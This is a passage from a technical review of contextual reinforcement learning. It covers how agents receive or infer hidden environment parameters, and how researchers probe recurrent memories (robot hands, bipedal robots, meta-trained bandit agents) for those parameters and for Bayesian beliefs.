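Here $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the return of an agent that learns both its policy and how to infer the context from its experience, using reward alone. $R_{\text{separate}}$ is the return of an agent whose inference is trained on some other objective. The first difference could be large and positive while the second is negative. The theorem that some problems have no optimal policy without the context already gave reason to expect that context is valuable.

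A fair test would hide the context from both agents and give both the same recent experience. Both would need the same encoder size, the same algorithm for learning the policy and the same amount of data. The only difference would be whether the reward signal changes the encoder. The researcher would compare the agents' returns on new contexts and probe both encoders there. Agents that see the context and agents with no memory would still be useful as reference points.

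Benjamins and colleagues became more cautious in the 2023 version of *Contextualize Me*. They only "theorize" that separating the two problems reduces complexity, and they add that simply including the context in the observation is not reliable.

### Results that went the other way

One of the comparisons added in later versions of the paper estimates how much performance is lost by using a single policy for many contexts. Benjamins and colleagues compared general agents, trained across variants of CartPole without seeing the context, with agents that each specialised in one variant. The general agents scored at least 30 reward points lower and finished about 40% fewer episodes. This is the optimality gap from the three-context example in a physical simulation, although part of it may come from the difficulty of training on many variants at once.

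If missing information were the whole problem, supplying it should close much of the gap. Sometimes it did:

| Environment | What varied | Effect of making the context visible |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | viscosity | better in training and on new contexts |
| Super Mario | level layout | no difference in training, better on new levels |
| CartPole | pole length and time between steps | better when steps were far apart |
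| Pendulum | length | no meaningful difference overall |
| CartPole | pole length and gravity | much worse |

In the Mario experiment, the hidden-context agent could see part of the level on the screen. The other agent also received the map of random numbers from which a program had generated the level. The two did equally well on the 16 training levels, but the agent with the map got further on 16 new ones. The map gave it extra information, since the screen does not show what lies ahead.

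In the Pendulum experiment, agents with visible context did better on some new pendulum lengths and far worse on others, which the average does not show. When they received every context feature, including those that never changed, some of the 20 training runs failed to produce a useful policy.

For the last row, Benjamins and colleagues suspect that gravity and pole length cancel out, so the agent does not need to know either. This explanation is not fully convincing, because even in a pendulum the two cancel only if they rise and fall together. If they vary independently, the ratio $g/l$ varies more than either one. And if they did cancel, the two kinds of agent should have done equally well, but the hidden-context agent did much better. The environment is also unclear, because the text describes CartPole and the figure's caption names Pendulum.

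An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for the same two features. In that version, DQN agents trained for 500,000 steps generalised better overall in CartPole when the context was visible. The 2023 agents used a different algorithm, C51, and trained for 100,000 steps. The benefit of visible context may therefore depend on the learning algorithm and the length of training as much as on the environment.

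Benjamins and colleagues also ran an automatic search over learning rates and other training settings on three environments. The search found good settings more often and more reliably when the context was hidden. An agent with visible context can therefore perform worse than one without it just because its settings suit a different problem.

### Other ways to give an agent the context

Nearly all of these agents received the context through concatenation, as extra values at the end of the state vector. The network then has to learn that the angle changes at every step while the length stays fixed. Other designs process the state and the context separately.

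One of them, cGate, appeared in the first version of *Contextualize Me*. It has one network for the state and another for the context, multiplies their outputs element by element, and passes the product to the layers that choose the action:

$$a=f\big(\phi(s)\odot g(c)\big).$$

On Pendulum, cGate beat concatenation by almost 200 reward points when the spread of contexts was 10% or 50%. At 25%, concatenating only the varying features did as well as cGate. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* that the published version of the CARL paper no longer includes cGate.

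Beukman and colleagues go a step further with the Decision Adapter. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the context and outputs the weights of a small module inside the policy network. If $x$ is the vector of activations at some layer, $A$ the module and $H$ the hypernetwork, the layer's output becomes

$$x' = x + A\big(x;\,H(c)\big).$$

The context thus changes how the network processes the state. In cGate, by contrast, it can only scale the state's features up or down.

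Beukman and colleagues first tested this on a simple control problem. The agent must keed a number $x$ close to zero, and its action $a$ changes $x$ at a rate of $c\cdot a$, so a negative $c$ reverses the controls. They trained agents on four values of $c$ (−5, −1, 1 and 5) and tested them on 201 values between −10 and 10. An agent that was not given $c$ did badly. Concatenation and cGate did reasonably well, and the Decision Adapter did best, especially outside the training range.

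In CartPole with varying pole length, all three ways of supplying the context worked equally well until Beukman and colleagues added irrelevant context values. These were always 1 in training and 0 in testing, and had no effect on the physics. Concatenation and cGate performed much worse as more of these values were added. The Decision Adapter with 100 irrelevant values still did better than concatenation with 20. The same pattern appeared with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose mass varied.

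It is easy to see why concatenation is vulnerable. A unit in the first layer computes

$$h = w_s\cdot s + w_c\cdot c + \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j d_j + b,$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_k$ are the irrelevant inputs. While they all equal 1, their weights simply add to the constant $b$, and training has no reason to make them zero. When they drop to 0, the unit's value shifts by $-\sum_j v_j$, and the shift tends to grow with $k$. The same thing happens inside the hypernetwork of the Decision Adapter. But there the state still has its own path through the main network, which may limit the damage.

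These experiments support separating the context from the state inside the network. They do not show that the two should be trained separately, because the reward signal trains every part of cGate and the Decision Adapter. The Decision Adapter also needs the true context, since its performance fell to about the level of concatenation when Beukman and colleagues added noise to the context.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Context Representation* (Munguia-Galeano, Tan and Ji, 2023) uses "explicit context" to mean the objects in a game's current state and what the agent can do with them, so the faster learning it reports is not evidence about fixed parameters like gravity.

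### Learning the context together with the policy

The 2021 claim lacked the comparison it needed until 2024, when Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad used CARL to compare two ways of inferring hidden context. Their paper, *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued for joint learning. Biedenkapp also co-authored CARL.

They argue that an agent that cannot keep training in a new environment has only one chance there. Its policy is fixed, so it will visit only some of the possible states. An encoder trained to predict the dynamics everywhere may use capacity on situations the policy never reaches. An encoder shaped by the policy's own training signal can concentrate on what matters for that policy.

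Both methods used the same kind of encoder, which compresses up to 20 transitions into two numbers. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. The policy receives the two numbers along with the current state. In the separate method, the encoder is first trained with a second network to predict the next state. The encoder's weights then stay fixed while the policy trains. In the joint method, training also adjusts the encoder using the errors of the policy and of the network that estimates future reward.

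Ndir and colleagues varied the time between steps in CartPole, the length in Pendulum, the engine power in MountainCar and the torso mass in Ant. In MountainCar, where a car must climb a steep hill, some power values were negative, which reversed the controls. The table gives the total reward over training (higher is better), in thousands, averaged over ten runs.

| Environment | Hidden, no encoder | Visible | Encoder trained separately | Encoder trained jointly |
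|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 287 | 284 | 285 | 286 |
| Pendulum | −116 | −81 | −109 | −79 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,105 | 104 | 511 |
| Ant | 58 | −21 | 54 | 62 |

In Pendulum and MountainCar, visible context helped a great deal, as in the 2021 experiments. Yet the separately trained encoder did worse than the jointly trained one in both environments, so an advantage for visible context does not imply an advantage for training the encoder separately. Ant is another case where concatenating the true context reduced performance.

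The results on test contexts are less one-sided. Ndir and colleagues rescaled the scores so that an agent acting at random scores 0 and an agent trained only on the default context scores 1. They also trained a random forest, a nonlinear probe built from many decision trees, to predict the true context from the encoder's two numbers. They report the probe's mean squared error. Comparing that error with the variance of the test contexts gives the $R^2$ values below, assuming the probe's data covered all the test contexts equally.

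| Environment | Test score, separate | Test score, joint | Probe $R^2$, separate | Probe $R^2$, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Pendulum | −0.10 | 0.38 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| MountainCar | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Ant | 0.94 | 1.05 | −0.23 | −0.12 |

The joint method scored higher in three of the four environments. But scores close to 1 in CartPole and Ant mean that an agent trained in a single context did about as well, so those environments provide little evidence about how best to infer the context. The other two environments gave opposite results. The joint method scored higher in Pendulum, and the separate method scored higher by a similar margin in MountainCar, even though the joint agents had earned far more reward in training there. On Pendulum lengths within the training range, the joint method scored 1.01 and the separate method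 0.47, but on lengths outside it they scored −0.03 and −0.48, so neither did better than acting at random.

Ndir and colleagues conclude that joint learning generally produces encodings that better capture the true context. The probe results support this less strongly than the raw errors suggest. In Ant, both probes did worse than guessing the average mass. In Pendulum, judged against the same kind of baseline, both probes recovered the length almost perfectly, and the one for the separate encoder did slightly better. Their typical error was under 3 cm, which is tiny for lengths of up to 10 m but not for the shortest pendulum, which is 1 cm long. If the same contexts appeared in the probe's training and test data, it may also have learned to recognise individual contexts, since each environment had so few.

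The probes show that a more decodable context does not guarantee better behaviour. In MountainCar, the joint encoder was more informative about the engine's power, but its policy generalised much worse. In Pendulum, the two encoders were almost equally informative about length, but their policies performed very differently.

This is a much fairer comparison than the one from 2021, but it covers only one kind of separate training, the prediction of the next state. The agents also had only five or six training contexts, so a policy could easily become too specialised. Both encoders relied on some privileged information during training. The 20 transitions had to come from the same context, so the algorithm needed a record of which stored transitions belonged together, although the encoder never received the context's value. Benad and colleagues later got good results by preventing the reward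 signal from training their encoder, but they also used a hypernetwork, so their agent's advantage over a recurrent agent cannot be attributed to separate training alone.

Biedenkapp's 2026 position paper does not revisit the 2021 claim. It calls concatenation "no silver bullet" and describes several alternatives, including hypernetworks, context-aware world models and Ndir and colleagues' joint method, without saying which is best. Biedenkapp proposes treating context imposed by the environment, such as gravity, differently from context that results from the agent's own behaviour, such as wear on its motors. Because the two change at different speeds, they may need separate encoders so that constant inputs do not drown out changing ones. As evidence that inferring context from experience can work outside simulators, Biedenkapp cites *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), which applied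 the approach to real robots.

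## The robot hand: cube size and gravity read from a policy's memory

Ndir and colleagues gave their agents a separate encoder to infer the context. A recurrent policy has no such encoder, but it could learn to use its memory to infer the context while it learns to earn reward. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of this in policies that OpenAI trained in simulation to control a real five-fingered hand.

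The hand had to turn a plain block to a requested orientation and, in a separate task, carry out the moves that solve a Rubik's cube, which ordinary software had worked out in advance. Each move was either a flip, which brings a different face to the top, or a quarter turn of the top face. Using a cube with built-in sensors, the best policy completed a full sequence of 43 moves on the real hand in two of ten trials, and at least half of the sequence in six.

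### Randomised training

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so a policy that fits one simulator too closely may fail on the robot. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's parameters from episode to episode, in the hope that a policy that handles every version will also work on the real robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes two ways a policy could adapt to each version. A separate module could estimate a chosen list of parameters from recent states and actions and pass the estimates to the policy. Alternatively, a recurrent policy could learn to keep whatever it needs in memory, so nobody has to choose the parameters. OpenAI's hand used a recurrent policy.

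Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this with automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Set every parameter to a value calibrated on the real robot, so that each range has zero width.
2. Pick one parameter, fix it at one end of its current range, sample the others from their ranges, and run the policy.
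3. After 240 such runs, average the number of goals achieved. If the average is at least 20, move that end of the range outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or less, move it back in.
4. Keep training the policy on environments from the current ranges, and repeat.

The measure of diversity is the ADR entropy, which is the average logarithm of the range widths. With $d$ parameters, each sampled uniformly between $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$, it is

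$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L).$$

Doubling every range adds 0.69 to this number.

The policy received noisy measurements of the fingertips and of the cube's position and orientation, along with the goal. It did not receive touch data, the cube's size or mass, or the strength of gravity. During training, the critic (the network that predicts future reward) also got exact positions and velocities, but not these parameters. The reward was for getting closer to the goal, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube, and included no term for estimating physical parameters.

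### What the probe found

The policy's memory was a layer of 1,024 LSTM units, a common type of recurrent unit. An LSTM keeps two vectors. The cell state $c_t$ carries information from step to step, and the hidden state $h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$ goes to the next layer. Here $o_t$ controls how much of each cell to pass on. Akkaya and colleagues trained a probe on the sum of the two vectors, $z=h+c$. The probe had one hidden layer of 64 units and predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average. They collected data at steps 1, 30, 60 and 120 (0.08 to 9.6 seconds into an episode) and tested the probe on newly sampled environments.

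The table shows the ranges of the four parameters. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer, calculated from the published ranges and averages assuming uniform sampling.

| Parameter | Range, block | Range, Rubik's cube | Accuracy of guessing (block / cube) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube size (mm) | 46–64 | 49–66 | 50% / 53% |
| Gravity (m/s²) | 6–14 | 6–14 | 53% / 53% |
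| Simulator time step (s) | 0.05–0.15 | 0.05–0.13 | 50% / 50% |
| Cube mass (g) | 23–179 | 36–158 | 65% / 56% |

At the first step, accuracy was close to chance. It then rose quickly, to over 80% for size in both tasks but only 50% to 60% for mass. This is consistent with evidence accumulating in memory. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the differences between parameters, including gravity and the time step, to how much each matters for the task. Mass was easier to predict from the block policy than from the Rubik's cube policy. They suggest this is because the block policy tosses the block around, so it has to avoid pushing too hard, while the Rubik's cube policy turns the cube more deliberately.

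The baseline makes the mass results hard to interpret. The published average mass is well below the middle of the range, so most cubes are heavier than average. A probe that ignored the memory and always guessed "heavier than average" would score 65% on the block and 56% on the Rubik's cube. An accuracy of 50% to 60% may therefore mean the memory contains no information about mass, and the block's higher score could also reflect its higher baseline. But a well-trained probe should not do worse than the baseline, so the data may have been more balanced than the ranges imply.

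The probe's accuracy on block size was far above the baseline, but the geometry may have made size easy to predict. The centre of a block lying flat on the palm is half the block's width above it, at 23 mm for the smallest block and 32 mm for the largest. Fingertips are also further apart when they hold a large block. The latest observation may therefore contain much of the information about size, although the added noise partly hides it. Akkaya and colleagues did not report a probe on recent observations alone, a probe on an untrained network, or results on data from a fixed random policy. They did test on new environments, which rules out memorisation.

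The entries of $h$ lie between −1 and 1, while those of $c$ can be much larger, so their sum, $z$, may mostly reflect the cell state $c$. The layer that chooses the action receives only $h$, so a parameter that can be decoded from $z$ may not be available to that layer at that moment.

### How precisely the memory encodes size

A second version of the probe divided the range of sizes into eight equal bins and gave a probability for each. With no information, the entropy of its output would be $\log_2 8=3$ bits. The entropy fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds and levelled off at around 2 bits. Two bits is the entropy of a choice between four equally likely bins, which together would cover 9 mm of the block's size range. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act optimally.

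That may explain the plateau, but the observations may also be too noisy to allow a more precise estimate, in which case a perfect observer would level off too. Checking this requires calculating the exact belief that the observations justify, which researchers can do in simpler environments. The probe could also be the limit. Akkaya and colleagues trained it only on data from 4.8 seconds into the episode, so it might miss information that the memory stores differently later. The entropy of the probe's output also measures its confidence, not its accuracy. An overconfident probe would have low entropy even if it were often wrong, so the 0.9 bits are a reliable estimate of the information only if the probe's probabilities are well calibrated.

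### Does more varied training make parameters easier to decode?

Akkaya and colleagues expected policies trained in more diverse environments to store more information about those environments. They probed four block policies for cube size at 4.8 seconds. The recovery column uses an assumed baseline of 50%.

| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Probe accuracy | Recovery | Average goals in a row on the real hand |
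|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.64 days | −0.881 | 0.68 ± 0.021 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 4.37 days | −0.135 | 0.75 ± 0.027 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Large | 13.76 days | 0.126 | 0.79 ± 0.022 | 0.58 | 13.3 |
| XL | not given | 0.305 | 0.83 ± 0.014 | 0.66 | 16.0 |

XL's ranges were on average about 3.3 times as wide as Small's, and the difference in accuracy between the two is much larger than the standard errors. But Small, Medium and Large are snapshots of a single training run. The later ones had more training as well as more varied environments, and they were better at the task. XL came from another, larger run. The differences in accuracy could therefore come from more varied environments, more practice, or both. It is also unclear whether all four probes used the same range of cube sizes. If each used its own policy's range, the wider ranges would have contained more cubes that were obviously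 large or small.

OpenAI had a policy that could have helped to settle this. It trained for almost exactly as long as Large and with the same settings, but used narrower ranges chosen by hand. Akkaya and colleagues tested it on the real hand, where it averaged only 2.7 goals, but did not report probing its memory. An earlier result suggests that ADR is not necessary for encoding size. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI's previous study of the block task, also used hand-chosen ranges, and a probe could tell larger blocks from smaller ones 80% of the time after five seconds. That study used a different network and simulator, so the 80% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

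Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) made the missing comparison in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, using the two-legged walking robot Cassie. They trained some recurrent policies with 61 randomised parameters and others with none, then trained a network to predict the parameters from each policy's memory. Randomised training did not make most of the parameters easier to predict. They suggest that any recurrent network compresses its recent history, and that this alone is enough to predict the parameters roughly.

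Randomisation made only one parameter clearly easier to decode: the forward position of the pelvis's centre of mass, which Siekmann and colleagues had varied most aggressively. The average decoding error was 1.77 mm with randomised training and 2.99 mm without it. They think the policies learned a way of walking that tolerates small changes in joint mass and damping, but that no single way of walking could cope with the whole range of pelvis positions. Randomisation still greatly improved behaviour on the real robot, where all ten randomised policies walked for at least 40 seconds, while the ten trained without randomisation averaged 11.7 seconds.

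More diversity in training does not always improve behaviour either. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), policies trained on broad ranges did not consistently transfer better than those trained on narrow or moderate ranges, even when only the broad ranges included the test conditions.

### Wiping the memory and changing the physics

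A probe cannot show whether the policy uses what it stores. Akkaya and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the Rubik's cube 50 times, and they interfered after the 10th and 30th flips. They averaged times only over trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the policy would have seemed to speed up as the harder environments dropped out.

Without interference, the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly 4 seconds, and failures were most common early on. The interventions had different effects:

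| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | Flips slow down, then recover; failures stay close to zero |
| Resample the physical parameters, keep the memory | Flips slow down, then recover; failures increase |
| Disable a random joint | Failures jump, then gradually decline |

Wiping the memory leaves the physics unchanged, so the slowdown shows that the policy had been using something in its memory. This could be the cube's size or a state variable, such as how fast the cube is turning. The slowdown was also smaller than the one at the start of a trial. Akkaya and colleagues explain that the cube begins in a random position but is well placed in the hand by the 10th flip. Part of the initial 1.6-second improvement is therefore not due to learning about the environment.

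Resampling the parameters is closer to a test of context. Akkaya and colleagues think failures rose because the policy was still acting in ways that suited the old physics. But trials that reach the 10th flip tend to have easier environments, so the newly sampled ones are harder on average. And if a cube suddenly grows while the fingers are holding it, even a policy without memory might drop it. Resampling the parameters and wiping the memory at the same time would help separate these explanations. If outdated information is the problem, the wipe should reduce the failures.

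After a joint broke mid-trial, the policy never quite performed as well as it did in trials where the joint was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory may have kept information about the intact hand, or that the policy had less time to learn about the fault.

Comparisons between policies also suggest that memory matters. In the 2018 study, the recurrent policy averaged 18.8 successful rotations on the real hand, compared with 4.7 for a policy without memory. None of these tests links behaviour to a particular parameter. Akkaya and colleagues did not report an intervention that could, such as editing the memory to encode a larger cube and checking whether the fingers open wider.

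### Why mass was hard to decode

If the low accuracy for mass is real, it has at least three possible explanations. Mass may make little difference to the best action, as Akkaya and colleagues propose. It may be hard to infer, or the memory may store it in a form that the probe does not detect.

The physics partly supports the second explanation. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) uses a simulation in which a finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness vary. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, whatever its mass, so video of free glides is enough to recover it almost exactly. Mass determines how much a given push changes the object's velocity, so estimating it requires some knowledge of how hard the push was. Estimates improve when touch and the finger's own movements are available. OpenAI's policy had no touch sensors. Its training also varied motor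 strength, so a cube could have responded sluggishly because it was heavy or because the motors were weak.

Tossing the block fits both explanations because it makes mass more important and also produces more evidence about it. Giving a policy the true mass as an input could separate these explanations. If its performance did not improve, mass would be unimportant for the task. Training the same network to predict mass from the same observations would show whether mass can be inferred at all. If mass can be inferred and also affects performance, the next step would be to probe $h$ and $c$ separately with more powerful probes. The form of the encoding may be the obstacle, since *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) found that randomising the visual appearance of environments made agents' representations more entangled.

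Mass might also be the wrong target. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, probed a recurrent policy for flying drones and chose the ratio of thrust to weight, which directly affects how a drone responds to its motors. A linear probe on a memory of only 16 units reached an $R^2$ of 0.949, and its estimates improved during the flight. The network was never trained to reconstruct any parameters, but it learned by imitating 1,000 specialist policies, each trained by reinforcement learning on one drone, rather than from reward alone. It therefore received far more detailed feedback about the right actions than the policy for OpenAI's hand did.

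### Newer manipulation policies

In *Beyond Binary*, Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the analysis on a robot hand with touch sensors, which had to balance a ball on a plate without seeing it. The policy received the force and location of contacts, and had a recurrent layer with 256 outputs. Linear probes recovered the ball's position fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.76 and 0.62 along the two axes) but its velocity poorly (0.23 and 0.15). Position and velocity are state variables, so to look for a context feature, Pan and colleagues ran the policy with balls of 50, 150 and 250 grams and reduced the layer's outputs to two dimensions. The outputs separated into clusters by mass as the episodes went on.

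This fits the idea that OpenAI's policy lacked evidence about mass, but the task makes mass unusually easy to observe. The fingertips hold up a 50-gram plate, so a heavier ball directly increases the forces the sensors measure. A probe on the sensor readings might also separate the three masses. Clusters of only three values are little evidence of how precisely the policy represents mass, and they do not show whether it uses the information.

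The results are weaker for vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) applied linear probes to seven of them and found that they encode mass, friction, size and other physical properties only weakly. Training on robot data made these properties harder to decode from the part of the network that processes language. In behavioural tests, most policies did not reliably adapt their movements to the object. Unlike people, the three that did adapt did not lift heavier objects more slowly.

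Some robot-hand developers no longer rely on such encodings emerging from reward. In *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026), an encoder receives the object's true size, mass and friction in simulation and compresses them, along with other privileged information, into eight numbers for a teacher policy. Reward trains the encoder and the teacher together. A student policy then controls the real hand using only the hand's recent joint history.

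## Meta-trained agents: comparing memory with the exact Bayesian belief

The probe on OpenAI's robot hand levelled off at about 2 bits of uncertainty about the cube's size. Either the policy stored less than its observations revealed, or the observations revealed nothing more. To find out which, researchers need to know what a perfect observer would conclude from the same observations. They can calculate this exactly for some simple families of tasks, and several studies have compared this conclusion with what agents trained on those tasks store in memory.

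### Learning to infer the current task

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. At the start of each trial, the training program draws a task $w$ from a distribution $p(w)$ and keeps it fixed. The agent does not receive $w$, but it has a recurrent memory and receives its last action and reward along with each observation. A trial may include several episodes of the same task, and the memory then carries over from one to the next. Training maximises the average return over tasks:

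$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{w}p(w)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;w,\pi\Big].$$

This is a contextual MDP in which the task is the hidden context. Tasks often differ in their rewards, such as where the goal is, and not only in their physics. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the agent can adapt to a new task only through its memory. The agent gets more reward when it acts as if it has identified the task, although the objective doesn't reward identification itself.

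### Why the true value is the wrong target

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between arms, like those of slot machines, that pay out at unknown rates. Suppose the training program draws each arm's rate $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, which is the Beta(1, 1) distribution. Each win on an arm updates the belief about its rate by adding 1 to the first number, and each loss adds 1 to the second. Seven wins in ten pulls therefore give Beta(8, 4), which has a mean of $8/12\approx0.67$ and a standard deviation of 0.13.

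Arms with true win rates of 0.5 and 0.9 can each win seven of ten pulls. If both produce the same sequence of wins and losses, the agent's memory is identical in both cases, and 0.67 is the right estimate for both. Scoring a probe against the true rate would give an error of 0.17 for the first arm and 0.23 for the second, even though the agent has made no mistake.

With a uniform prior, the highest $R^2$ that any probe can expect for the true rate after $n$ pulls is $n/(n+2)$:

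| Pulls of the arm | Highest expected $R^2$ for the true rate | Highest $R^2$ for the mean of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1 |

An $R^2$ of 0.83 after ten pulls would thus be the best possible score. A clearly higher score on a large set of new arms would mean that information about the rate was leaking in from a source other than the pulls.

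The belief includes uncertainty as well as a mean. One win in one pull gives Beta(2, 1), which has the same mean as seven wins in ten, 0.67, but a larger standard deviation, 0.24. An agent with many pulls left has more to gain from trying this less-tested arm again, because the arm may turn out to be excellent and the agent can drop it if it is not. A probe should therefore predict both parameters of the Beta distribution, or its mean and spread. The belief also depends on the training distribution. If most training arms had low win rates, drawn from Beta(1, 5), the same seven wins in ten would give Beta(8, 8) and an estimate of 0.5.

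When the history determines the hidden quantity, as it does for some hidden automata, the belief puts all its probability on the true value, so the two targets are the same.

There is a good reason to expect training to produce such beliefs. Among all the training arms that happen to win seven of their first ten pulls, the next pull wins two times in three. An agent trained to predict the next pull does best on average by answering 0.67, although nobody ever shows it that number. Choosing between arms is harder, because each pull also provides information. If $b$ stands for the beliefs about all arms and $b'$ for the beliefs after the next result, the value of pulling arm $a$ is

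$$Q(a\mid b)=\sum_r p(r\mid b_a)\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(a'\mid b')\Big].$$

An agent that always picks the arm with the highest value is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other agent with the same information earns a higher average return over the task distribution. Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that full meta-training must produce such an agent, and that its memory will track the belief.

### Comparing two machines state by state

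Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both claims on 14 families of tasks with known exact solutions. In ten, a network had to predict the next outcome of a random process, such as a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the network learned from reward. Episodes lasted 20 steps. The networks' LSTM memory had 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits.

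For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues compared the probabilities that the network and the exact solution gave for the same observations. For bandits, they compared expected rewards, because several policies can be optimal. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact solutions. In the examples they plotted, this remained true when episodes ran for 30 steps instead of 20. Networks from different runs behaved differently early in training, then converged on the same behaviour.

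A trained network and an exact Bayesian agent could behave the same way but compute differently. Mikulik and colleagues therefore compared their internal states, using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if each state of the second corresponds to a state of the first, so that both move through matching states and give the same outputs. The researchers gave both agents the same history, which in the bandits came from the network's own pulls and rewards. They then trained a nonlinear map from the network's memory to the exact belief and another map in the opposite direction, and tested both maps on 500 new episodes.

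When the exact solution started from the belief that the map had read out of the network's memory, it gave nearly the same outputs as the network. When the network instead started from a memory reconstructed from the exact belief, the outputs did not always agree. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the memory keeps information that the belief does not, so the belief alone is not enough to reconstruct it. For example, win-loss-win and loss-win-win justify the same belief, but they may leave the network in different states, and training does not require the network to merge them.

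The method may have contributed to this mismatch. When Mikulik and colleagues rebuilt a memory from a belief, which is a kind of intervention, they set only the two to four main directions of variation and left the others at their averages. Those other directions accounted for 3% to 12% of the variance in trained networks, and the output may depend on them.

The control with untrained networks matters even more, because in the bandits the belief was often about as easy to recover from a network with random weights as from a trained one. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own memory state, so the map from memory to belief can do the counting itself. The first few directions also captured 93% to 98% of the variance before training, so a compact memory is not a sign of learning either. The evidence that training taught the bandit agents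 to use a belief therefore rests more on their outputs than on how well a probe can recover the belief from their memories.

These results concern small problems in which training converged, and they depend on the objective. An agent that maximises average return ignores the risk of unusually bad outcomes and treats unfamiliar situations as if their uncertainty were known. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changes the meta-training procedure to produce agents that are sensitive to both risk and unfamiliarity. The exact belief may still be a useful probe target for such an agent, but the Bayes-optimal policy is no longer the right standard for its behaviour.

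### How memory and belief change during training

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tracked the relation between memory and belief as agents improved. Their environments were general partially observable problems rather than families of meta-learning tasks, but some had a hidden feature that stayed fixed for the episode. In the T-Maze, the first observation reveals whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent must remember this until it gets there. In the Varying Mountain Hike, the agent sees only a noisy altitude reading and does not know which way it is facing, so it must work out what its movement commands do.

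Each agent learned to predict future reward using one of five types of recurrent cell. During training, Lambrechts and colleagues repeatedly estimated the mutual information between the agent's memory and the belief. They computed the belief exactly in the mazes and approximated it with a set of sampled states in the mountain environments. Both the return and the mutual information rose during training, and cell types with lower mutual information tended to have lower returns.

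| Environment | Linear correlation of information and return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, corridor length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, corridor length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze with random moves, length 50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the shorter deterministic maze, the belief has an entropy of 6.67 bits under the best policy, because 102 states are equally common. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

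These totals reveal little about how well the agents remember the fixed feature, the layout. The 102 states combine 51 positions with two layouts, so the layout accounts for 1 bit and the position for 5.67. An agent whose memory tracked the position perfectly but lost the layout would exceed 5 bits and still take the wrong turn half the time. A separate measurement for the layout would have shown when the agents learned to remember it. The correlations also do not show that the information caused the higher returns, since training could improve both.

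Lambrechts and colleagues did make one such separation, by adding irrelevant variables that drifted at random and that the agent observed with noise. During training, the memory came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, and both trends continued long after the agents had reached the best policy. The fall is what one would expect if recurrent networks start out retaining some information about everything they observe and reward training gradually removes what doesn't matter. With four irrelevant variables, however, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them.

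The rise in relevant information also appeared when Lambrechts and colleagues generated the histories with noisier policies, including a fully random one, so it was not just a side effect of the agent visiting different places as it improved. The information was lower when behaviour was more random.

### Replacing the memory with the answer

Researchers can also test what an agent's memory contributes by replacing it with the information it is supposed to hold. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, did this with RL², a standard meta-learning agent whose LSTM memory carries over between episodes. Their comparison agent, RL¹, lost its memory after every episode but received the task's identity from the second episode on.

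Alver and Precup used two environments with two tasks each. In the bandit, one arm always paid 1 and the other always paid 0. Both agents chose at random on the first pull and correctly on the next nine, for an average total reward of 9.5. In the corridor, the goal was at the left or right end. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second, taking 15.5 steps on average. They conclude that the memory of RL² acts as a belief about the task.

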